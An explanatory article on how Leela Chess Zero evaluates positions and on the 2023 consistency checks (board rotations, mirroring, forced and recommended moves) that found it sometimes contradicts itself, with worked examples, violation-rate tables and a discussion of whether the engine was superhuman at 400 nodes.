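# Evaluation inconsistencies of Leela Chess Zero under board transformations and forced moves

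## What does Leela Chess Zero compute when it evaluates a position?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) is a free, open-source chess engine that plays far above human level. Volunteers started it in 2018 as a public counterpart to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that had shown that a neural network can master chess by playing against itself. DeepMind had described its method in a paper but had not released the program. According to an early ChessBase profile, *Leela Chess Zero*, programmers first applied the method to Go, in a program called Leela Zero, and then adapted the work to chess.

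Given a position, Leela proposes a move and gives a numerical evaluation of the position. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes that a novice could recognise by comparing Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value, such as a board without pawns and the same board rotated 180 degrees. Most of the evaluations agreed closely, but a few were very far apart. How much such a gap matters depends on what the evaluation measures and how Leela computes it.

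### The network and the search

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela consists of an executable that runs the search and a neural network that the executable loads from a separate weights file. One release of the engine can therefore run many networks, so anyone who reports a test has to name both the release and the network. Fluri and colleagues used engine release 0.29 with the weights T807785.

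The network takes in an encoding of one position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which is higher for moves that look more promising. The value is the expected result for the player to move, on a scale from -1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). Leela's newer networks split the value into separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. According to Leela Chess Zero's guide to its networks, the main ones, the "T" networks, learn entirely from self-play, in which a network plays a batch of games against itself, the training program adjusts it based on what worked and what did not, and the adjusted network plays the next batch.

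The network could play chess alone by always making the move with the highest preference. Leela normally also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position and averages the network's estimates along it. The name comes from older programs that played random games to the end and counted the results. Leela uses the network's estimates instead of random games.

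The search proceeds one simulation at a time, and each simulation has the same steps:

1. It starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, at each position taking the move with the highest score under a fixed rule.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position and runs the network on it once. (If the game has ended there, the actual result replaces the network's estimate.)
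3. It carries the new estimate back up the path to the start, reversing the sign at every step because the two players have opposite interests, and updates the running average of each move on the way.

The rule in the first step decides where the effort goes. In AlphaZero's form, the score of a move *m* is

score(*m*) = q(*m*) + c · P(*m*) · √N / (1 + n(*m*))

Here q(*m*) is the average result found so far for the move, P(*m*) is the network's preference for it, n(*m*) is the number of simulations that have gone through it, N is the number that have reached the position where the move is chosen, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with a high P(*m*) that few simulations have tried. The second term shrinks as more simulations go through a move. Leela's own rule works in the same way, but its constant grows slowly during the search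 and it treats unvisited moves more carefully.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a player has three legal moves, A, B and C, with preferences of 60%, 30% and 10%. Let c be 1, let unvisited moves start with an average of 0, and count the position at the top of the tree as the first visit. The search then goes as follows, with every estimate given from the point of view of the player to move in that position.

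| Simulation | Move explored | New estimate | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | -0.1 | -0.1 | – |
| 2 | B | +0.3 | -0.1 | +0.3 |
| 3 | B | +0.1 | -0.1 | +0.2 |
| 4 | A | -0.3 | -0.2 | +0.2 |
| 5 | B | +0.2 | -0.2 | +0.2 |

The first simulation goes to A because the network rates it highest. The resulting estimate for A is slightly bad, so in the second simulation A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.42, and the search picks B. After five simulations, B has three visits and A has two. C, which the network rated lowest, has none.

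The engine plays the move with the most visits, here B. Fluri and colleagues use that move's evaluation, 0.2, as the evaluation of the whole position. The average over all five simulations would be only 0.04, because it would include the two visits to A, a move that a sensible player would not make. Using the best move's evaluation avoids this, but if the search settles on a poor move, the position gets that move's evaluation.

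### Why more nodes make the engine stronger

Each position the search examines is a search node, and the number of nodes a user allows is the search budget. The 2023 tests used a default budget of 400 nodes per position, which is few for an engine but enough for superhuman play.

Extra nodes help for two reasons. The network's estimates contain errors, and an average of many estimates is usually closer to the truth than any single one. The second reason, which matters more in chess, is that a move can look excellent until one particular reply refutes it. The network may miss that reply when it evaluates only the position before the move, but a search of thirty nodes after the move will often find it. The bad results then lower the move's average, and the selection rule directs later simulations to other moves.

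Looking just one move ahead makes a network measurably stronger. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), by Leela Chess Zero's developers, compares two ways of solving chess puzzles with a network and no tree search. In the policy test, the network's top-ranked move is chosen. In the value test, the network evaluates the position after every legal move, typically about thirty of them, and the move with the best result is chosen. The network was slower in the value test but about 150 Elo stronger. Elo is the rating scale used in competitive chess, and a 150-point lead corresponds to scoring about 70% against the weaker side.

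Search cannot always correct the network's errors, because it distributes its nodes according to the network's preferences. When the node budget is small, a move that the network rates very low may receive no nodes. If that move is the refutation, the search misses it too.

The network's first estimate of a position can already involve some look-ahead, before the search begins. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a Leela network without the search and found that it internally represents future optimal moves, and that in certain positions its output depends on these representations.

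### From q and d to a chance of winning

For every possible move, the search returns two numbers, which the paper's appendix calls q and d. After the move, q estimates the expected result of the game for the player making it, where a win is 1, a draw is 0 and a loss is -1, and d estimates the probability of a draw. The position's evaluation is the q of the best move.

An evaluation of 0.2 is therefore not a 20% chance of anything. It is an average of wins, draws and losses, and several different mixtures produce the same average. To recover the chance of winning one needs d as well. Write w for the probability of a win and l for the probability of a loss. By the definition of an expected value,

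q = w · 1 + d · 0 + l · (-1) = w - l

and because the game must end in one of the three results,

w + d + l = 1, so w + l = 1 - d

Adding the two equations cancels l and leaves 2w = q + 1 - d, which gives

w = (q + 1 - d) / 2

Subtracting them instead gives l = (1 - d - q) / 2. With q = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the player's chance of winning is (0.2 + 1 - 0.5) / 2 = 0.35, the chance of losing is (1 - 0.5 - 0.2) / 2 = 0.15, and the chance of a draw is 0.5. These chances are estimates because q and d are estimates.

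If d were 0 in the same example, the position would be sharp, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing. If d were 0.8, the player would win 20% of the time and never lose. All three positions have an evaluation of 0.2. Fluri and colleagues count inconsistencies in q but label their example boards with winning chances, which are easier to read, so readers have to convert between the two. When d stays the same, a gap of 0.2 in q is a gap of ten percentage points in the chance of winning. When d changes too, the gap in winning chances may be larger or smaller.

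Fluri and colleagues describe the estimate as the expected outcome under optimal play by both sides. Under optimal play, a chess position has one definite result, so its true value is exactly 1, 0 or -1, and a q of 0.2 reflects the engine's uncertainty about which. The training differs slightly from this description, since the network learned from games between copies of itself, and those copies make mistakes.

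### Whose evaluation it is

Leela always reports q for the player to move, whether that is White or Black, so the sign reverses after each move. If White is to move with an evaluation of 0.2 and makes the best move, a perfectly consistent engine then reports -0.2 for Black. The draw probability stays the same, while the chances of winning and losing swap, so Black has a 15% chance of winning and a 35% chance of losing.

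Leela evaluates a position from the perspective of the player to move, so comparing a position with its successor requires flipping the sign of one evaluation. An evaluation of 0.2 followed by -0.2 is complete agreement, while 0.2 followed by 0.2 is a gap of 0.4, because each evaluation favors a different player. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change whose turn it is, so those comparisons need no sign change.

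### The network of 2023 and the network of 2026

The tested network, T807785, came from the training run test80, or T80, since the first digits of a network's number identify its run, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Networks and Runs*. Even-numbered runs are the project's main runs and aim for maximum strength, while odd-numbered runs test ideas on much smaller networks.

The internal design of T807785 is less certain. AlphaZero used a residual network built from convolutions, which process each square together with its neighbours and pass information across the board layer by layer. Leela Chess Zero's *2022 Progress!* (2023) describes the first step away from this design. During 2022, a contributor rebuilt the policy, the part of the network that produces move preferences, around attention, which lets every square draw directly on every other. The post presents replacing the whole network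 with a transformer, which uses attention throughout, as an option that had only just become available. Release 0.29 dates from that period, so T807785 was probably a convolutional network with an attention-based policy. The run's name does not settle this, because by February 2024 the developers were describing T80 as sharing its architecture with T2, a later design.

The project has since moved to transformers that treat each of the 64 squares as a separate input unit. Without search, the preferred moves of its strongest line, BT4, play 270 Elo better than those of T78, the project's best convolutional network, which corresponds to scoring about 83%. BT4 also uses fewer parameters and less computation, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024). Much of the gain comes from how the network encodes the geometry of the board. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe,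 2024) identifies this encoding as the critical choice and reports a network that clearly outperforms AlphaZero's with an eighth of the computation. *Chessformer*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a gain of over 100 Elo from integrating a design of this kind into Leela. None of these comparisons includes T807785, the tested network, so they give only a rough idea of how much stronger the newer networks are.

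Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* shows that, as of December 2025, the project was sending a version of BT4 to the main engine tournaments. This version has 15 blocks and 1,024 filters (the width of each layer). Release 0.29 could not have run it, because the project added support for BT3 and BT4 networks in version 0.31, according to its *Releases*. The project's record of its tournament configurations lists a BT4 network, on a build of version 0.31, for a championship final in mid-2024.

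The search has changed less. *lc0 v0.32.0* introduced a choice of search algorithms but kept the classic tree search as the default. The main alternative searches a graph, so when two move orders lead to the same position, it can store that position once and reuse the results. Version 0.32.1, from November 2025, mostly fixed bugs and improved speed. In an April 2026 message, which Jung (2026) reposted on a German computer-chess forum in *Lc0 Status Update*, the developers hoped for a new release "soon" but had not decided whether to make the graph search the default. Their attempts to feed BT4 back into the self-play loop had only regained its earlier strength. Training had suffered interruptions since January, when a storage server went offline during a data-centre move.

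Leela's tournament results slipped in the same months. It lost to Stockfish in six consecutive finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known contest between engines, from Season 23 in 2022 to Season 28 in 2025, according to the table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The two finals in 2023 were the closest, at 52 points to 48 each, and the last ended 57.5 to 42.5. Leela did not reach the Season 29 final in early 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the qualifying scores as 35 points for Stockfish, 34 for the newcomer Reckless and 31 for Leela. Leela's evaluations still have a large influence on Stockfish, because the developers of Stockfish 19 used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of positions they trained their own network on.

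## Which of its evaluations ought to agree?

A single evaluation from Leela is almost impossible to check. Every chess position has a definite value, but nobody has solved the game. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, by Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, points out that human players cannot judge an engine's evaluations because they rely on engines for their own. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023) explains that, in practice, a tester who plays worse than the engine has no grounds for calling one of its evaluations wrong.

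Endings with up to seven pieces are an exception, because tablebases, which are databases of perfect play, give the correct result for them. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) used tablebases to count Leela's mistakes in endings with three and four pieces. The positions that Fluri and colleagues tested in 2023 were larger. Their generated pawnless boards had eight pieces each, and their middle-game positions from master games had at least ten.

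### The formal rule

One can know that two positions have the same value without knowing what the value is. Fluri and colleagues build their method on this. Let x₁, x₂, … be inputs to a model and y₁, y₂, … the true answers, which may be unknown. Let P be a relation among inputs and Q a relation among answers, both simple enough for a person to verify. A consistency check needs a fact about the true answers:

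if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds.

The model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if its outputs obey the same rule for all inputs:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) holds.

Q can be an inequality or an equality. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. In chess, P might be "the second position is the first turned upside down, and neither has pawns or castling rights", and Q would be "the two values are equal".

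One counterexample is enough to show that the model made an error. When P holds for some inputs, Q must hold for their true answers. If Q fails for the model's outputs, at least one of them is therefore wrong, although the rule does not identify which. Passing a check does not prove that the outputs are correct, since an engine that evaluated every position as 0 would pass all four of the chess checks.

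This way of testing, called metamorphic testing, is older than its use on chess engines. *Metamorphic Testing*, by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, defines its relations as necessary properties of the function under test, across several inputs and their expected outputs. If a relation among the true answers has exceptions, a failure may be the tester's mistake and not the engine's, so each check needs a proof from the rules of chess.

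The proofs need a definition of a position's true value. Write V(s) for the value of position s to the player to move. If the game is over, V(s) is -1 for checkmate and 0 for a draw. Otherwise

V(s) = the largest value of -V(s after m), over all legal moves m.

The minus sign is there because the next position is valued from the opponent's point of view. The rules impose a draw after enough consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn move, so every game ends and this definition gives each position exactly one value. Two positions therefore have equal values if their legal moves match one to one, the positions after matching moves match in the same way, and finished games match finished games with the same result.

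### Board transformations

An empty chessboard has eight orientations: the original, three rotations (90, 180 and 270 degrees) and four reflections (left to right, top to bottom, and across each long diagonal). Fluri and colleagues apply the seven rotations and reflections to positions without pawns or castling rights. All eight versions of a position should receive the same evaluation.

Here is a small example with White to move, next to the same position rotated 180 degrees. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's.

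```
   original                 rotated 180 degrees
8  k . . . . . . .          R . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
6  . K . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .          . . . . . . K .
2  . . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . R          . . . . . . . k
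   a b c d e f g h          a b c d e f g h
```

On the left, White mates by moving the rook to h8. On the right, the rook mates on a1. The same mate exists in every orientation:

| Orientation | White king | White rook | Black king | Mating move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | b6 | h1 | a8 | Rh8 |
| 90° clockwise | f7 | a1 | h8 | Rh1 |
| 180° | g3 | a8 | h1 | Ra1 |
| 270° clockwise | c2 | h8 | a1 | Ra8 |
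| Left to right | g6 | a1 | h8 | Ra8 |
| Top to bottom | b3 | h8 | a1 | Rh1 |
| Across the a1–h8 diagonal | f2 | a8 | h1 | Rh8 |
| Across the a8–h1 diagonal | c7 | h1 | a8 | Ra1 |

Under the Laws of Chess published by FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a rook moves along its rank or file, a bishop along a diagonal, a queen along any of these, and a king to an adjoining square. A knight moves to one of the nearest squares that is not on its own rank, file or diagonal. Rotating or reflecting the board may exchange ranks with files, but it keeps straight lines straight, diagonals diagonal and neighbouring squares next to each other. Each legal move therefore has exactly one counterpart on the transformed board. Check, checkmate and stalemate also match, because the Laws define them through attacks and legal moves. No move can add pawns or restore a lost castling right, so the same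 argument applies to every later position. Some of the transformations turn light squares into dark ones, but no rule about moving a piece depends on the colour of a square.

The argument fails for most of the transformations when there are pawns on the board, because pawns move only forward. A half turn would carry a white pawn from e2 to d7, one step from promotion. Of the seven transformations, only the left-to-right reflection preserves the direction of the pawns, and Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used it on positions with pawns when they ran similar tests on language models. The reflected position is still not equivalent if either side has castling rights, because the reflection moves the kings from the e-file to the d-file, where they cannot castle. In Hu and colleagues' rotation test, 223 of the 500 original positions had castling rights that the rotated versions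 lacked. Those pairs were not strictly equivalent, and they discarded any pair whose two Stockfish evaluations differed too much. Fluri and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their positions without castling rights. They scored each position by the largest evaluation difference that its transformations produced.

### Position mirroring

A position with pawns and castling rights also has an equivalent, but producing it takes more than turning the board. One reflects the board top to bottom, changes the colour of every piece and gives the move to the other side:

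```
   White to move            Black to move
8  . . . . k . . .          . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . K . . .          . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . P . . .          . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .          . . . . p . . .
3  . . . . . . . .          . . . . k . . .
2  . . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .          . . . . K . . .
   a b c d e f g h          a b c d e f g h
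```

On the left, White wins because its king is on the sixth rank in front of its pawn. On the right, Black has the same win, with its pawn moving down the board. In both positions, the true value for the player to move is 1.

The reflection reverses the direction of the pawns, and the change of colour reverses it again, so every pawn still moves forward. Starting and promotion ranks also still match. Pieces stay on their files, so kings and rooks that could castle still can. Rotating the board 180 degrees and changing the colours would also keep the pawns moving forward, but it would put the kings that started on the e-file on the d-file, where they could not castle.

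A tester building the mirrored position can get the castling rights or the en passant square wrong. Fluri and colleagues describe the rest of the game state, such as castling rights, as fixed, which has to mean that the rights follow the pieces. If only White could castle before, only Black can castle afterwards. Hu and colleagues state this explicitly and also reflect the square on which an en passant capture is possible, so e3 becomes e6.

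The expected sign also depends on whose point of view the evaluation takes. Leela evaluates for the player to move, so an evaluation of 0.2 should stay 0.2 after mirroring. Hu and colleagues asked their models for evaluations from White's side, which should change sign. In their example, Stockfish gives a position +25 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and its mirrored version -25, so the two evaluations agree perfectly.

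### Forced moves

In the next position White is in check from the rook on e1. The king has no safe square and White cannot capture the rook, so the only legal move is to put the bishop on f1.

```
   White to move
8  . . . . . . k .
7  R . . . . p p p
6  . . . n . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . B . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . r . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

V is defined as a maximum over legal moves. When a position has only one legal move, the value before the move is therefore exactly the negative of the value after it, and we can prove this without judging which move is good.

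Suppose Leela evaluates this position at +0.30 for White. After the bishop moves, it is Black's turn, and a consistent engine would report -0.30 for Black. If Leela instead reports -0.05 for Black, which is +0.05 for White, the evaluation difference is 0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25. In general, the difference is the absolute value of the sum of the two reported evaluations, here |0.30 + (-0.05)| = 0.25.

The forced-move check also holds if q is only a forecast of the result. The position before a forced move determines the next one, so reaching it adds no information.

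### The fifty-move counter and repetition

A position's value depends partly on information that is not visible on the board. A player may claim a draw when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, or when the same position occurs for the third time. The proofs above hold only if the related positions have the same record of these moves and repetitions.

If a king move is forced after 99 half-moves without a capture or a pawn move, it becomes the hundredth, and the opponent can claim a draw. If a tester then gives the engine the new position with the counter set to zero, the draw claim disappears, and the true values of the positions before and after the move may differ even though the engine has made no mistake. A third repetition can cause the same problem. Forsyth–Edwards Notation, the usual one-line text format for a position, includes the counter but, as Hu and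 colleagues note, not the history of the game.

The boards in the transformation check have no earlier game, so repetition cannot make their correct values differ, and the fifty-move counter doesn't matter if it is the same for every version. The positions in the other checks come from the middle of master games, where players capture and push pawns often enough to keep the counter low. The three equalities are exact when the counter and the history match, and mismatches in either are unlikely to explain many large differences.

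### Recommended moves and the 1/N allowance

The last check extends the forced move to ordinary positions. Fluri and colleagues play the move that Leela rates best and compare the evaluations before and after it. If the recommended move really is a best move, the definition of V again makes one value the exact negative of the other. The condition is important, as this ending with Black to move shows:

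```
   Black to move
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . k . . .
6  . . . . P . . .
5  . . . K . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black has four legal moves. Moving the king to e8 draws and the other three lose, so the true value for Black is 0. If an engine recommends e8, the value after the move is 0 for White, and the two values agree. If it recommends d8, the value after the move is 1 for White, so even an engine that evaluated both positions correctly would show a difference of 1. A violation here means that either one of the two evaluations or the recommended move is wrong.

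Another reason Fluri and colleagues treat this check as approximate is that uncertainty falls as the game goes on. With N half-moves left to play, they expect the two evaluations to differ by roughly 1/N, and they do not count differences of that size as failures. Their thresholds allow for this difference when at least 20 half-moves remain, since the lowest one they report is 0.05, or 1/20.

If q is the expected result under optimal play, as they describe it, the correct allowance would be zero. Optimal play leaves no uncertainty for a move to reduce, so a best move keeps the value unchanged however many half-moves remain.

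It makes more sense if q is a forecast by an engine that cannot search to the end of the game. A forecast that starts at 0.20 from White's side must reach 1, 0 or -1 by the end. If White wins 40 half-moves later, the forecast has risen by 0.80, an average of 0.02 per half-move, which is roughly the size that Fluri and colleagues allow.

But that is the average after rises and falls cancel, and it does not limit any single step. If the forecast is as good as it can be, so that nobody can predict whether it will go up or down next, the squares of its steps add up, on average, to the variance of the final result. With q = 0.20 and a draw probability of 0.5, that variance is 0.5 - 0.20² = 0.46. Spread evenly over 40 half-moves, it gives a typical step of √(0.46/40), or about 0.11, which is more than four times 1/40.

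This figure is probably too high for the recommended-move check, because in a real game much of the movement in a forecast comes from moves the engine did not expect, and it does expect the move it recommends. Still, a difference of 0.05 or 0.1 after a recommended move may arise only because the second search starts one half-move later. The same difference after a forced move or a rotation cannot be explained this way. Fluri and colleagues say they mainly use "hard" constraints, for which every violation is a real bug. The recommended-move check does not meet that standard at low thresholds.

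The check also covers only one move. Suppose Leela follows its own recommendations for ten half-moves and its evaluation, always stated for White, falls by 0.04 each time, from 0.40 to 0. The check records no violation because no single difference reaches 0.05. A comparison along the whole line would find the total difference of 0.40.

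## How often did Leela contradict itself?

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran the four checks on a single Leela network, T807785. They published the results in June and revised the paper in October to add tests of Stockfish and of a larger search budget. At a threshold of 0.25, the violation rate was 0.6% for board transformations, 0.2% for recommended moves, 0.02% for forced moves and 0.01% for position mirroring.

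Besides chess, the paper covered forecasts of future events and legal judgments, where it tested mainly language models. Chess was the only one of the three areas in which a model already outplayed every human. In the same year, Fluri and colleagues also presented the chess and forecasting experiments at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### The positions

The forced-move, recommended-move and mirroring checks each used 400,000 middlegame positions from Caissabase, a database of master-level games. Fluri and colleagues left out openings and endings because other people have already studied them heavily and partly solved them. There is no agreed definition of the middlegame, so they combined several into a rule that a program can apply. A position qualified if it met four conditions:

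- It occurred after move 15.
- It had at least 10 pieces, counting pawns and kings.
- More than 5 of the pieces were neither pawns nor kings.
- It had at least one queen, or more than 6 pieces that were neither pawns nor kings.

The second condition excludes very little, because a position that meets the third already has six pieces and two kings, and needs only two more pawns or pieces to reach ten. The fourth condition is stricter. Two queens and four rooks meet it, but a position without queens needs at least seven other pieces, such as four rooks and three bishops.

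Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so the board transformation check used 200,000 randomly generated ones. In each position, both sides have a king and the same three other pieces, such as a queen, a rook and a knight. Material is therefore always level, but the pieces can stand on squares they would hardly ever reach in a real game.

It is unclear how they found 400,000 middlegame positions with only one legal move. They give one set of selection rules for the positions in all three game-based checks, but the forced-move check cannot have used the same positions as the recommended-move check. When a position has only one legal move, Leela has to recommend it, so on the same positions the two checks would be identical and have the same violation rate. But the rates at the lowest threshold were 7.1% and 19.7%.

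They most likely searched the database for positions with a single legal move. Such positions are rare, so they would have had to search far more than 400,000 positions in all. Their published code and data may show whether they did this.

In a middlegame, a player with only one legal move is almost always in check, and a series of checks can produce several such positions in one game. If many of the 400,000 forced-move positions came from the same games, they provide less independent evidence than the same number of positions from separate games would.

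### The settings

Leela normally runs parts of its search in parallel. It sends positions to the network in batches, and the order in which parallel threads finish varies from run to run. The same position can then receive slightly different evaluations on two occasions, and a consistency check could mistake this noise for a contradiction. To prevent this, Fluri and colleagues made the engine deterministic, mainly with these settings:

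| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | 1 | A single thread runs the search |
| TaskWorkers | 0 | No helper threads take over parts of the work |
| MinibatchSize | 1 | The network evaluates one position at a time, so each result enters the tree before the next simulation starts |
| MaxPrefetch | 0 | The engine does not evaluate extra positions in advance |
| SmartPruningFactor | 0 | The search keeps considering moves that can no longer catch up with the leading one |
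| TwoFoldDraws | false | The search does not treat a position's second occurrence as a draw |

They report that this setup slows the engine down but does not weaken it. Computation on graphics processors still varies very slightly from run to run, but they judged the effect negligible. A large evaluation difference therefore comes from how the network and the search handle the two positions, and it would recur if the test were repeated.

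The budget of 400 nodes per search was a compromise between speed and strength. Speed mattered because the checks needed about four million searches, or 1.6 billion nodes. The transformation check required eight searches for each of 200,000 positions, and the other three checks each required two searches for each of 400,000 positions. According to the June version, all the Leela experiments together would have taken 73.5 days on a single graphics processor.

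### The violation rates

The table gives the June 2023 results for T807785 at 400 nodes. Each cell contains the violation rate at one threshold, followed by the approximate number of positions. Positions above one threshold also count towards every lower one.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 19.1% (38,200) | 6.2% (12,400) | 0.6% (1,200) | 0.08% (160) | 0.02% (40) | <0.01% (under 20) |
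| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.7% (78,800) | 2.6% (10,400) | 0.2% (800) | 0.02% (80) | <0.01% (under 40) | <0.01% (under 40) |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 7.1% (28,400) | 0.2% (800) | 0.02% (80) | <0.01% (under 40) | <0.01% (under 40) | 0% (0) |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% (1,600) | 0.07% (280) | 0.01% (40) | <0.01% (under 40) | <0.01% (under 40) | 0% (0) |

The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. A rate of 0.02% of 400,000, for example, could mean anything from 60 to 100 positions.

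About four in five positions passed the transformation and recommended-move checks even at the strictest threshold, 0.05. The share was 93% for forced moves and 99.6% for mirroring. If the draw probability stays the same, a 0.05 difference in evaluation changes the chance of winning by only 2.5 percentage points, which would rarely matter to users.

A difference of 0.25 is 12.5 percentage points under the same assumption, enough to change an evaluation from balanced to a clear edge for one player. If the difference exceeds 1.0, the two evaluations must have opposite signs, so Leela rated the same player as ahead in one position and behind in the other. Differences above 1.0 occurred for a handful of transformed boards and recommended moves, but never in the forced-move or mirroring checks.

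The 78,800 recommended-move violations at the 0.05 threshold are not all errors, because the check allows for small differences only roughly. Violations at higher thresholds are much more likely to be real errors, and the violation rate falls to 2.6% above 0.1 and 0.2% above 0.25.

A rate of 0.2% is one position in 500. If a player consulted Leela at 400 nodes before each of 25 middlegame moves per game, and the positions resembled those in the sample, a recommended-move violation above 0.25 would come up about once in 20 games, and one above 0.5 about once in 200.

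The recommended-move rates were similar when measured again. Fluri and colleagues later compared several search budgets, including 400 nodes. At 400 nodes, the rate above 0.1 was 2.5% in the June version of the comparison and 2.6% in the October version, compared with 2.6% in the main table. The rate above 0.25 was 0.1% in the June version and 0.2% in both the October version and the main table.

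Chance in sampling the positions affects the counts of the rarest violations most. If the 200,000 artificial boards are independent draws, a count of 160 has a margin of error of about 25, while a count of 40 has a margin of about 13, or a third of its size.

### Why the rates are not directly comparable

In the table, Leela failed most often on board transformations and recommended moves and far less often on mirroring. The transformation and mirroring results are not directly comparable, because a transformed position had seven chances to fail and a mirrored position had one. Fluri and colleagues recorded only the largest difference for each board, so one evaluation that was far off made the board a violation, even if the other six matched perfectly.

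The published rates still put limits on how often a single transformation failed on average, assuming each comparison was between a transformed board and the original. At a threshold of 0.05, 19.1% of the boards had at least one failure. The average failure rate per transformation was therefore between 2.7%, if each of these boards failed only one of its seven comparisons, and 19.1%, if each failed all seven.

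| Threshold | Average single transformation | Recommended move | Forced move | Position mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7% to 19.1% | 19.7% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% to 6.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 0.25 | 0.09% to 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

Mirroring remains the most reliable of the four even after this correction. At each threshold, its failure rate is well below the lowest possible rate for a single rotation or reflection. At 0.05, a single rotation or reflection may have failed more or less often than a forced move, but from 0.1 upwards it failed more often. The order of recommended moves and a single rotation or reflection is uncertain at 0.1 and 0.25, because the rates for recommended moves fall inside the possible range for a single rotation or reflection.

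Another difference is that the transformation check used randomly generated boards, while the others used positions that strong players had reached. A high contradiction rate on the artificial boards could come from the transformations or from the boards themselves. Mirroring works on any position, so running it on the same 200,000 boards would have separated these two explanations, but the published mirroring results cover only positions from games.

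### Was the engine superhuman at 400 nodes?

Fluri and colleagues present their results as mistakes by a superhuman model. If Leela at 400 nodes were only as good as a strong human, the results would still show contradictions but would be weak evidence about superhuman systems.

A chess player raised this objection in a comment on the authors' online summary of the paper. The commenter argued that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman at the search limits used in the paper, and that it might not be superhuman even at 1,600 nodes. The commenter estimated that its play over the tested range went from strong amateur to perhaps grandmaster level. The experiments took days of computing time, but each position got much less than the few seconds of search an ordinary user would allow.

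One of the authors replied that an outside test had rated a 2021 version of Leela at roughly 3000 Elo with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000, and that Leela's contributors thought newer versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. After a private exchange with an author, the commenter withdrew most of the objection and accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes, though probably not with one.

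The difficult part of the outside test is connecting engine ratings to human ones. Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, did this through an old engine, Fruit 2.2.1. Fruit was rated 2830 on the SSDF list, whose scale rests on hundreds of games between computers and humans. It got that rating on an old processor, so Meloni cut its thinking time to make up for using a computer about six times faster. Stockfish then played Fruit, and also played itself at different node budgets to extend the scale upwards and downwards. The whole test, including Leela, took more than 110,000 games.

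On this scale, Leela's rating was above 2200 with one node and around 3000 with 100. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the two budgets in the author's reply gives a rating of about 3200 for 400 nodes. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A 300-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 85%.

This estimate depends on Fruit's old rating and on the assumption that differences between engines carry over to games against people. Meloni also used network 67743, an earlier one than T807785.

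A second test, a tournament between several chess programs, gave Leela exactly 400 simulations per move but used a different network, T82. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela reached a rating of 2858. Stockfish 16 reached 2711 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move and 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position.

Leela's tournament rating of 2858 is not on the scale used for human players. Ruoss and colleagues tied the tournament scale to the results of one of their own models against bots on Lichess, an online chess site. That model was rated 2299 against bots but 2895 in fast games against humans, which they describe as grandmaster level. They warn that the tournament and Lichess ratings are not directly comparable, so the difference between the model's two ratings should not be added to Leela's. Within the tournament, Leela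 was still rated 559 points above that model, which corresponds to scoring about 96% under the Elo formula.

Only one piece of evidence concerns T807785 itself. For the October revision, Fluri and colleagues played their 400-node Leela against Stockfish 15.1 in matches of at least 1,000 games, varying Stockfish's node budget. The two engines were level when Stockfish had about 81,000 nodes. According to Meloni, an older release, Stockfish 13, needs fewer than 100,000 nodes to defeat Fruit or a top human player. The tested Leela is therefore at least as strong as the best humans, but the margin is unknown.

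Together, the tests make it very likely that Leela at 400 nodes was superhuman in normal chess, but they do not cover the artificial boards. Meloni started games from standard openings, as did Ruoss and colleagues, and nobody has measured how well Leela plays from random pawnless positions with eight pieces. The claim that a superhuman engine contradicted itself is therefore strongest for the checks on master games.

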